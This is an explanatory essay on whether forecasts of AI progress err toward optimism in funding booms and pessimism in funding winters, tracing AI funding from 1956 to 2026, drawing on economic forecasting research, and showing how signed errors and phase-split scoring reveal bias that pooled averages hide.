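# Do AI progress forecasts err differently during funding booms and funding winters?

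## AI forecasts, funding booms and funding winters

Researchers have been forecasting the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) since they founded the field in the 1950s, and investors, company heads and professional forecasters have since joined them. Funding for AI has risen and fallen more than once in that time. Many people think forecasters predict too much progress when funding is plentiful and too little when it is scarce. If they are right, an accuracy figure averaged over all years is misleading, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

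In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion until 1997, and Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts Simon's prediction among the signs of early over-optimism. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported forecasts from 339 experts on topics including the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, and only a 20% chance by 2030, according to Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone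 underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that hardly anyone had predicted such progress in mathematics. The panel made its forecasts during the largest investment boom AI has ever had, a time when experts are commonly believed to promise too much.

A forecast is an overshoot if the forecaster expected more progress than happened, or the same progress sooner, and an undershoot if the forecaster expected less progress, or the same progress later. Simon overshot by thirty years. The panel's median expert did not put the odds at 50% until the 2030s, and so undershot by several years. However, a single outcome cannot prove a probability estimate wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

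In a funding boom, money for AI research and companies grows fast and expectations are high. In a funding winter, funders cut or freeze money for AI, or for one branch of it, after disappointment. A forecast's phase is the boom or winter in which the forecaster made it.

### Where the forecasts come from

Expert surveys put the same questions to many AI researchers at once, usually asking how likely some milestone is by a given year, or by which year it becomes as likely as not. They reach people who would never publish a prediction. Their weakness is wording. In a 2023 survey the median researcher gave even odds to machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but to the full automation of labour only by 2116, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out in a review for the research organisation RAND. Surveys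 are also a recent habit. Muehlhauser knew of one on human-level AI from 1972 and then of none until 2005. (Human-level AI means AI that can do essentially every task a person can.)

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities on questions with a fixed closing date, and the organisers later score them. Prediction markets let people bet on such questions, and the price serves as the probability. Both attract superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on world events. Sarma and colleagues say that markets and forecasting platforms react quickly to news and have a good record on short-term, well-specified questions. They trust these sources less for forecasts over decades, because a distant question ties up a bettor's money for years and a thinly traded market is easy to manipulate. The 2025 panel combines features of a survey and a tournament,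 because its members are experts who forecast every month on questions that can later be marked right or wrong.

Statements by the heads of laboratories and companies make up the rest of the record, and nearly all of the record for the early decades. Nobody selects these speakers by sampling, and researchers seldom score their predictions for accuracy. The speakers rarely give probabilities, and their wording can be so loose that Muehlhauser, reading Simon's predictions in context, could not always tell what Simon had meant.

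The three kinds of source are not spread evenly over the funding cycle. The 1960s forecasts are public statements by pioneers, while those from the 2020s also include large surveys, scored panels and markets. Differences in error between the two periods may therefore reflect the kind of forecaster as well as the level of funding.

### The money, 1956 to 2026

AI research began with very little funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that AI researchers treat as the start of their field, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started with "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". The US Air Force and Navy funded Simon's work, on a scale the National Research Council calls modest. Simon therefore made his chess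 forecast, the usual example of boom-time exaggeration, before the first funding boom began.

That boom began in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) repeats an estimate that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, most of it at MIT and Stanford. The agency held no formal competitive review and asked for no particular deliverables. Simon's collaborator Allen Newell remembered telling ARPA only in general terms what the money was for (quoted in Roland, *Strategic Computing*, 2002). These sums were small, though, compared with total Cold War spending on computers.

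The cuts came piecemeal. In 1966 a scientific committee, ALPAC, criticised machine translation so harshly that US agencies stopped paying for it. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the Pentagon kept its new rules. In Britain the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile review of the field in 1973, and the government ended support for AI at all but two universities. DARPA then moved money out of robotics and let its speech-understanding programme, which had received $3 million a year since 1971, end after five years without the planned follow-up. George Heilmeier, who took over the agency in 1975, wanted milestones and a measure of success for every project.

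It is unclear how much total American AI funding fell in the 1970s. The National Research Council found that DARPA's funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell around 1970, though demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Roland writes that DARPA supported AI well into the 1970s, and uses the heading "AI Autumn" for this period. The evidence for an American winter in that decade consists of individual episodes, with no yearly totals for comparison, and Muehlhauser lists changes in funding levels among the questions still to investigate.

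In the 1980s, the excitement was over expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of hand-written rules taken from interviews with specialists. The computer maker DEC said that an expert system for checking customers' orders and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for intelligent computers, and fear of Japanese competition led the US and British governments to spend more on AI. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to a Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Total US federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Muehlhauser cites an estimate from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

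The AI boom then collapsed, as cheaper workstations destroyed the market for the specialised computers that ran expert systems. Companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. DEC had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing. Part of its budget for basic research in information sciences, which included AI, shrank from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. Haigh sees a two-decade slump. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010, and by 2010 authors were using the phrase "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at its peak.

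The decline in the quiet years was mainly in use of the term "AI". US patents related to AI rose from roughly 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although changes in the patent office's rules account for some of the increase. Firms were building the techniques into ordinary software without advertising them as AI.

Funding grew again in the 2010s with neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014, and large technology firms soon put billions into acquisitions and research teams. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, an article on Stanford's AI index, reports that investment in AI has grown roughly 40-fold since 2013. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that corporate investment more than doubled in 2025 to its highest level yet. AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*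 gives the index's total for corporate investment as $581.7 billion, including $344.7 billion of private investment. By July 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of $100 billion a year, according to Todd.

The present boom is larger than the earlier ones and is funded differently. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, describes twentieth-century AI as mostly academic and government-funded, and today's as mostly commercial and investor-funded. Simon's generation had to satisfy a few officials in one agency, while a company head in 2026 has to satisfy shareholders and customers, so there is no strong reason to expect their forecasts to have the same bias.

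### Why nobody agrees on the dates

| Account | Dating |
|---|---|
| Popular summaries, such as Wikipedia's | Winters in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 |
| Russell and Norvig's textbook | "Early enthusiasm" 1952–1969, overlapping with "a dose of reality" 1966–1973 |
| Nils Nilsson's history of AI | "Boomtimes" from about 1975 to 1985 |
| Muehlhauser | Peak of hype 1956–1973, a second wave in the early 1980s |
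| Haigh | Steady growth through the 1970s, then one winter from the late 1980s lasting two decades |

A forecast from 1976 is a winter forecast on the popular dates. Nilsson, who worked in the field at the time, would class it as a boom forecast, because the promise of applications had kept overall funding up despite the Lighthill report and the Mansfield Amendment. The 1972 survey, the only one for more than thirty years, is also hard to classify. It falls before the first winter on the popular dates, but near the end of the period of disillusionment on Russell and Norvig's dates. Anyone comparing boom forecasts with winter forecasts has to settle such cases first, and there are so few forecasts from the period that reclassifying one or two could change the answer.

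Haigh's case against a first winter rests mostly on membership figures. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. This is good evidence that the field did not shrink, but membership does not measure funding, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories may have suffered while everyone else flourished. Those laboratories employed Simon, Minsky and McCarthy, who made many of the recorded predictions, so the laboratories' budgets matter more here than membership. According to the National Research Council, those budgets held up fairly well. The case for a funding winter in the 1970s therefore looks strong for Britain and for a few American specialities, but weak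 for American AI as a whole.

The second winter is easier to date than the first, although its start is less clear than the date 1987 implies. Federal AI funding was still rising in 1988, but excluding Strategic Computing, it had begun to fall, from $165 million to $159 million. The end is even harder to date, with popular accounts placing it in 1993 and Haigh placing it around 2010.

Much of the disagreement arises because the branches of AI have had their own cycles. Machine translation lost its American funding in 1966, the same year the Stanford Research Institute opened a new AI centre and a year after ARPA raised Stanford University's allocation. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for neural network research, according to Russell and Norvig, dwindled to almost nothing. Speech recognition was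 well funded for five years from 1971, then had no large DARPA programme until 1984. During the expert-systems boom the major textbooks left neural networks out or dismissed them in a couple of sentences, and their revival, according to another Haigh column in Communications of the ACM, went on largely under the name of machine learning. Cycles also differed between countries. AI funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while American companies were closing their AI groups.

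In 1967, a translation researcher could have made a forecast during a funding winter while a robot builder made one during a boom. It makes sense to classify a forecast about a particular branch of AI by that branch's funding. A forecast of human-level AI belongs to no branch, so the analyst must choose between the field's total funding and the funding on which the forecaster personally depended. One can indicate a boom while the other indicates a winter.

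People are also poor judges of whether they are in a boom or a winter. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, the year the first winter begins in popular accounts, and remembered it as being in "explosive growth". The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 conference panel, where Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, the Japanese government pulled out, and every start-up folded. He called this unlikely, but most of it had happened by the end of the decade. Federal funding more than doubled first, so anyone who took his warning as the start of the winter would have been three or four years early.

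Experts have also been poor at forecasting AI investment. Bazir reports that the 2025 panel expected private AI investment to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion by 2030. The Stanford total for 2025 was already $344.7 billion. The two series don't quite match, since the growth rate that AI to ROI quotes implies a Stanford total of about $152 billion for 2024. After scaling for that difference, the 2025 total is still well above the panel's figure for 2030. It is unknown whether 2026 is the middle or the end of a boom. Sarma and colleagues consider another winter plausible and say that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash, among other things, could cause one.

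To test whether booms produce overoptimistic forecasts, researchers have to define booms and winters by budgets and investment totals, and fix the dates before looking at the forecast errors. Muehlhauser's "peak of hype" runs from 1956 to 1973 largely because of what people were predicting in those years. That is a fair way to write the history of a mood, but it would make the test circular, because the forecasts used to define the boom would also be the ones tested. Identifying a winter by the disappointment that followed the failed forecasts of the 1960s creates the same problem.

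Dating booms and winters by funding has its own drawback, because funding also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Senator Mike Mansfield was reacting to the Vietnam War, not to missed forecasts of a computer chess champion, and Reagan-era budget cuts helped shrink Strategic Computing. Such a cut meets only half of the definition of a funding winter, and might reduce forecasters' confidence less than one that follows a public failure.

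### Three positions

One view is that funding booms make forecasts too optimistic because money and attention reward large promises, like those Simon's generation made. On this view, forecasts from the 2020s should be discounted. Muehlhauser encountered this argument often enough to investigate it, and Haigh leans toward it when he compares Sam Altman's and Elon Musk's dates for human-level AI with Simon's.

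Todd argues the opposite about the present boom, that nearly everyone has underestimated AI progress. By Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most over the eighteen months to October 2026. AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, while company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Discounting the experts' forecasts further would have made them less accurate.

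The third position is that the record contains too few forecasts, selected too unevenly, to answer the question. About 70% of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups of people, and the collectors may have found only the forecasts that were easy to find. Sarma and colleagues add that the field still has too few forecasts with known outcomes to check anyone's calibration, that is, whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

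## How funding could push forecasts in one direction

Funding can affect the errors in AI forecasts in at least five ways, not all in the same direction. Forecasters may overreact to recent success or failure. Reporters may quote optimists in good times and doubters in bad. Researchers and founders may promise more when promises bring in money. Each of these three would make forecasts too optimistic in a boom. But a forecaster who forgets that budgets grow will expect too little progress in a boom. Some forecasts also attract money that helps them come true, which can make a bold forecast less wrong than it would otherwise have been.

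Forecasts can err in different directions depending on whether they are made early in a boom, during a winter, or at the turn between them, when funding stops growing and starts to fall. The target date matters too, because a two-year forecast made early in a boom usually reaches its target date during that boom, while a twenty-year forecast may reach it after a crash.

### Overreaction to recent news

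A forecaster sees a run of successes, takes it as a sign of something exceptional, and raises the forecast more than the successes justify. After a run of failures, the forecaster lowers the forecast too much.

The best measurements of this come from the stock market. For *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues collected analysts' forecasts of how fast American companies' earnings per share would grow over the next three to five years. For every December from 1981 to 2015, they sorted the companies by forecast into ten groups of about 236. Analysts expected growth of 38% a year in the most optimistic tenth and 4% in the most pessimistic. Over the following year, shareholders earned 3% on the optimistic tenth and 15% on the pessimistic one. The forecasts for the optimistic tenth implied that average earnings per share would rise from $0.16 to $0.70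 in three years, but they reached only $0.21.

The analysts were reacting to real evidence. Very few companies become another Google, and those few are concentrated in the optimistic tenth, but analysts overestimate how many there are. In the model that Bordalo and colleagues fitted, a rational forecaster changes the forecast by K × surprise, where K is smaller when earnings are noisier. Actual forecasters change it by K × (1 + θ) × surprise, where θ is zero only if they are rational. The estimated θ is near one, so analysts react about twice as strongly as they should. If a good result justifies raising expected growth from 10% to 13%, they raise it to 16%.

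To test whether the analysts were knowingly flattering companies that investors already liked, Bordalo and colleagues looked at share prices around the days when companies announced their earnings. Shares in the optimistic tenth did poorly on those days, so investors, who had their own money at stake, had believed much the same thing as the analysts.

If AI forecasters behave like this, they overshoot more and more until the boom ends, then undershoot in the winter. The stock data cast doubt on the start and end of this pattern. Before the optimistic companies became favourites, their results had beaten investors' expectations for years. An AI boom probably also starts with successes that few people expected, so its earliest forecasts may be too low. The model also predicts that analysts will be too gloomy about the pessimistic tenth, but they were too optimistic about it too. The evidence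 for overshoot after success is much better than the evidence for undershoot after failure.

### Who speaks, and whom reporters quote

Published forecasts can shift even if no forecaster changes their mind. Suppose a hundred researchers hold fixed views on when human-level AI will arrive, spread evenly from 10 to 60 years away. In a boom, reporters quote the twenty with the shortest timelines, whose forecasts average 15 years. In a winter, they quote the twenty with the longest, whose forecasts average 55. A historian reading the newspapers would conclude that expert opinion had moved by 40 years.

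On this account, published forecasts overshoot during a boom and at the turn into winter, and undershoot during the winter. A survey of everyone in the field would not show this swing, which is one reason to compare surveys with statements people volunteered. But funding also affects who is in the field to be surveyed. It draws in newcomers with high hopes, and when it dries up, doubters have the most reason to leave. The people who stay may be the believers, so a survey taken in a winter could overshoot.

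Economics offers little direct evidence on this route, but recent forecasting exercises show how much forecasts depend on who is asked. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* contrasts two groups of skilled forecasters. Samotsvety, a forecasting team, expected large changes from AI, while the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute picked for a 2022 tournament were more sceptical. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reports that in the same tournament the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that by 2070 AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, while the experts gave 16%. A reporter could therefore have published an estimate about four times higher by asking the experts instead of the superforecasters.

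### Promises that pay

A forecaster who needs money has a reason to sound hopeful, and that reason is stronger when the consequences of a broken promise are milder. ARPA's open-ended grants in the 1960s let researchers make bold promises at little risk, but under Heilmeier's milestones a broken promise could end a programme. A researcher would therefore have had good reason to sound bolder in 1965 than in 1976, even if their private beliefs never changed. If funding affected forecasts this way, they should overshoot in the boom and at the turn, then undershoot in the winter.

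That prediction requires the incentive to reverse when funding falls, and it may not. Researchers usually attribute analysts' optimism about the pessimistic tenth of companies to incentives, and that optimism persisted through bad news. A laboratory close to losing its grant might also promise more than one with secure funding. If the pressure to be hopeful is constant, forecasts will be too optimistic in both booms and winters, and the bias will not depend on the funding phase.

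The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) growth forecasts provide a partial test of whether incentives bias forecasters. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, Beaudry and Willems (2018) found that between 1990 and 2016 the IMF's forecasts of the next year's growth were 0.58 percentage points too high on average. They mention a reluctance to "rock the boat" as a possible reason. Forecasts were about 0.43 points more optimistic for countries in IMF lending programmes, as critics had long suspected, but Beaudry and Willems could not distinguish this gap from zero once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. The IMF seems to have been too optimistic about the kind of country that borrows from it, whether or not it was lending at the time. This is weaker evidence for incentives than the stock market provides for overreaction. In AI, incentives should matter most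 in statements by people who are raising money, since survey respondents gain little by promising progress.

### Treating today's funding as permanent

A forecaster who starts from current budgets and allows for little growth will leave out much of the money and computing power that a boom brings. Progress then arrives sooner than forecast, which is the opposite of the error that overreaction, selective quotation and incentives produce in a boom.

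Forecasts of AI spending provide direct evidence of this. The 2022 tournament asked how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About thirty superforecasters answered. Their median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and the figures for the later years implied that spending would double every 8.4 years. According to Hadshar, many of the forecasters had estimated the current cost and added "a modest multiplier". By July 2023, the largest training run (the computation that produces a finished AI model) had already cost more than the median forecast for the end of 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending and computing, found that the cost of the leading training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which means it doubled in less than ten months.

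A mistaken assumption about spending can cause a large error in a forecast's dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built a model of when developers could afford enough computing to train an AI that transforms the economy. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into the model, the median came out at about 2090. Their assumption about spending growth was the largest single cause of the gap. The superforecasters would probably have rejected Cotra's model, so 2090 was not their own forecast.

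These forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated it in two other technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Fast-growing AI budgets could explain the contrast, though so could other differences between the fields.

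Expecting little change is usually sensible. On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* explains why people keep this habit, using the example of a disaster with a 2% chance of striking each year. The disaster takes fifty years to strike on average, and until it does, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

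Late in a boom, forecasters may have learned to expect growth and simply extend the trend. Their danger is that the growth stops. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how large the resulting error could be. They used a measure from the evaluation group METR, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model it depends on the computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing. Both factors therefore grow with computing, and

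growth rate of task length = c × growth rate of computing,

where c is a constant that Whitfill and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's past. If computing grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of task length.

They then fed OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, into the model. It puts AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, while simply extending the trend gives 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Anyone who extended the trend without accounting for the spending slowdown would predict these milestones too early by those amounts. The model assumes that only computing, not researchers' labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. It would fail if AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more computing, and they call the assumption contestable. They also tested the relationship within two families of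 models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes. A single slope fitted well (R² of 0.91), but the gains levelled off somewhat at the largest sizes.

Growth in training computing could slow because funding falls or for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. If the investment fails to bring in revenue, companies may cut back sharply, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training computing. Epoch AI identifies a limit unrelated to investor sentiment. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and developers will reach that length around 2027.

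Spending was still climbing in late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is roughly a fourfold increase each year. Two more years at that pace would bring Anthropic's spending to about $640 billion a year, more than all corporate investment in AI in 2025. Growth at this rate has to end at some point, but the slowdown may not be close, because financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, according to an August 2026 case study on the same page.

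During a funding winter, forecasters who assume that budgets will stay at their current level can err in either direction, depending on the target date. They will overestimate progress if budgets are still falling, but once budgets have reached the bottom, they will underestimate progress for any date after the recovery.

### How economists miss turning points

Economists who forecast national growth make a similar mistake. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, which together had 153 recession years, and counted how often the average private forecast was for a fall in output.

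| When economists made the forecast | Recessions they foresaw, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 |
| October of the year before | 14 |
| April of the recession year | 84 |
| October of the recession year | 118 |

Economists' forecasts for bad years, made in April of the year before, were too high by 5.85 percentage points on average. For boom years, their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low even in December of that year. People commonly believe that AI forecasters do the opposite, aiming too high in booms and too low in bad years.

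Part of this pattern comes from the method. An and colleagues identified recessions and booms by the growth that actually occurred. If honest forecasters cannot foresee shocks, their forecasts will tend to look too high in years chosen for low growth and too low in years chosen for high growth. A study that defined AI booms by rapid progress would produce the same pattern.

How economists revise their forecasts is better evidence of a real fault. For each point they moved a forecast between October and April, they moved it on average another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. If they had used all the news at once, one revision would not help predict the next, so this pattern suggests they were responding to news slowly. In recession years the pattern disappeared, but their forecasts still came down too late.

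An and colleagues consider three explanations for why forecasters miss recessions: they lack information, they lack an incentive to predict a recession, or they are reluctant to change their minds. A forecaster's reputation may suffer more from wrongly predicting a recession than from missing one that everybody else missed too. But that would not explain why economists also miss booms. An and colleagues lean somewhat towards a lack of information. The errors of private forecasters and the IMF also had a correlation above 0.9, although the two presumably face different pressures.

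### Forecasts that bring in money

Investors and governments act on forecasts. The standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The American chip industry based its planning on it, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Sarma et al.). Even an alarming forecast can attract money. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, had helped DeepMind get funded and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

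If an optimistic forecast raises money that speeds up the work, the predicted event comes sooner and the forecast turns out less over-optimistic. During a funding winter, a pessimistic forecast can likewise make itself more accurate by reducing funding. Britain's cuts after the Lighthill report affected most of the researchers who might have proved Lighthill wrong. A careful forecaster who does not expect other people's optimism to bring in billions will predict too little progress.

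The effect may reverse when the cycle turns. Beaudry and Willems tested whether optimistic forecasts do harm later, using a design close to an experiment. The head of an IMF country team shapes its growth forecast, and the IMF regularly moves these chiefs between countries. Some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others, and Beaudry and Willems measured each chief's optimism only from forecasts for other countries. Countries that received more optimistic chiefs were more likely to fall into recession in the following years, apparently because governments and private borrowers had taken on more debt. Earlier studies had found that false good news lifts an economy in the short run, so optimism seems to help at first but do harm later.

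The argument assumes that the IMF does not send its optimists to countries already heading for trouble. Beaudry and Willems consider this a safe assumption because hardly anyone can tell which countries those are. AI differs in that the money pays for the progress being forecast, so the early lift may be larger. The later danger is similar if companies borrow against progress that comes late. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

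### The predicted signs together

| What bends the forecast | Early boom | Turn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction to news | Growing overshoot | Largest overshoot | Undershoot |
| Choice of who speaks | Overshoot | Overshoot | Undershoot |
| Incentives to promise | Overshoot | Overshoot | Undershoot |
| Funding treated as permanent | Undershoot | Overshoot | Overshoot while budgets fall, then undershoot |
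| Forecasts that bring in money | Less overshoot | More overshoot | Less undershoot |

Forecasts made as a funding boom turns into a winter should be too optimistic on every account. The accounts disagree about the early boom, when the net error depends on who is forecasting. Founders seeking investors have a strong incentive to promise fast progress, and they know how much money is coming. They should therefore be less likely to underestimate progress than superforecasters, who have no such incentive and are used to a world that changes slowly.

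Forecasts of training costs were both too low and too high during the same boom. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was exceeded before the end of 2023. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). That was too high, unless some laboratory spent more in secret, since leading runs still cost about $500 million in early 2026. Cotra, who in 2020 had deliberately allowed for growing budgets, forecast $1 billion for 2025, which was too high by a factor of about two. The superforecasters' error was much larger, even though they made their forecast two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date.

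### What carries over from economics

The stock analysts overreacted to news and the economists underreacted, perhaps because the analysts were forecasting three to five years ahead and the economists at most two. Bordalo and colleagues also found some underreaction at short horizons in their own data. If AI forecasters are similar, they could underestimate next year's test scores and predict human-level AI too early during the same boom. Averaging their errors across both kinds of question would hide this.

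The stock market evidence also compares fashionable and unfashionable companies within the same year. The closest equivalent in AI is a comparison between branches of the field, such as expert systems and neural networks in the 1980s. The stock market evidence is therefore less useful for judging whether everyone becomes too hopeful at once.

Earnings and growth rates tend to return to normal after an extreme year, so reacting strongly to such a year is a mistake. But AI capabilities have no normal level to return to. A forecaster who took each success as a sign of much more to come would have lost money on fashionable shares, but might have predicted AI progress well in a decade when computing power grew severalfold each year.

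Analysts and economists also forecast the same few quantities repeatedly, and learn within months or a few years whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may never find out. Without feedback to correct them, all these biases could be worse, but they are also hard to detect. Bordalo and colleagues had 35 years of forecasts for thousands of companies, and An and colleagues had 153 recessions. AI has had two or three booms. The forecasters within each boom share social networks and incentives, as Sarma and colleagues note of today's forecasters, and this can lead them to make the same mistake. A thousand forecasts from a single boom may therefore contain little more information about the effect of booms than a handful would.

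## How phase-dependent bias is measured, and how a pooled score hides it

Most accuracy scores record how far off a forecast was but not the direction of the error. If forecasters overshoot in booms and undershoot in winters, an analyst who pools all years may find no bias, or may find that the forecasts were poor without learning how to improve them. To detect the pattern, the analyst has to keep the direction of each error and look at booms and winters separately.

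### Signed errors

For a forecast of when something will happen, the signed error is

error = actual date − forecast date.

Simon expected a computer chess champion by 1967 and had to wait until 1997, so his error was +30 years. For a forecast of a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems for AI systems), the subtraction runs the other way:

error = forecast score − actual score.

If forecasters expect 60% and the best system reaches 75%, the error is −15 points. With both formulas, a positive number means an overshoot and a negative number means an undershoot. On benchmarks where a lower number is better, the analyst has to flip the sign, as Prieto (2023) did in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

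A ten-year forecast of an event that hasn't happened yet can be at most ten years too late, but it can be too early by any amount. Simon's ten-year forecast was 30 years too early. A few errors that large can make forecasts look too early on average even if most were too late, so it helps to report the median as well. It also helps to divide the actual wait by the forecast wait and compare the ratios on a logarithmic scale. Simon's ratio is 40/10, or 4. Someone who expected to wait forty years and waited ten would get 1/4, which is an equally large error on that scale.

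Many forecasters give probabilities for several years instead of a single date. Analysts usually take the year in which the probability reaches 50% as the forecast date, which discards the forecaster's uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, advises against this for surveys and prefers to report the years in which the probability reaches 20% and 80%.

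The analyst also has to decide what counts as the actual outcome. Dovern and Jannsen (2015), in *Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle*, found that economists looked more biased when judged against revised growth figures than against the figures first published. Measured bias can depend even more on this choice for AI milestones, because people can argue for years about whether a machine has met a loosely worded prediction.

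### How pooling hides opposite errors

Given n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ, the two usual averages are

mean error = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

mean absolute error = (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / n.

Suppose 30 forecasts from a boom are six years too early on average, and 30 from a winter are six years too late. The pooled mean error is (30 × 6 − 30 × 6) / 60 = 0, so the forecasters look unbiased.

Early and late errors do not cancel in the mean absolute error, but this score does not show their direction. If all sixty forecasts miss by exactly six years, it is six years whether every forecast was too early, early and late forecasts were mixed at random in both phases, or forecasts were too early in booms and too late in winters. Someone using the next forecast needs to know which pattern holds. They should add six years if all the forecasts were too early and change nothing if the errors were random. If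 the errors depend on the phase, they should add six years in a boom and subtract six in a winter.

When one phase has more forecasts than the other, the pooled mean error can be misleading. With 50 boom forecasts and 10 winter forecasts, and the same errors as before, the pooled mean error is +4 years. An analyst who added four years to every forecast would leave the boom forecasts two years too early and make the winter forecasts ten years too late.

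For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that forecasters give every milestone a 50% chance, in booms and winters alike. After the boom forecasts 30% of the milestones happen, and after the winter forecasts 70% do. If there are equal numbers of each, half of all the milestones happen, so the pooled forecasts look perfectly calibrated. Each forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, because 0.5² is 0.25, so the pooled Brier score is 0.25 too.

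A forecaster who knew the pattern would have said 30% in the boom and 70% in the winter. The boom forecasts would then have scored

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21,

and the winter forecasts would have scored the same. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the bias, which is 0.2 in each phase.

In this example the analyst has to average p − o within each phase, without squaring, which gives +0.2 for the boom and −0.2 for the winter. Computing a separate Brier score for each phase would not show the difference, since it is 0.25 in both. Averaging p − o works only if "yes" always means more progress, so the analyst must first reverse questions such as "Will the best score stay below 80%?" Otherwise errors will cancel within a phase as well.

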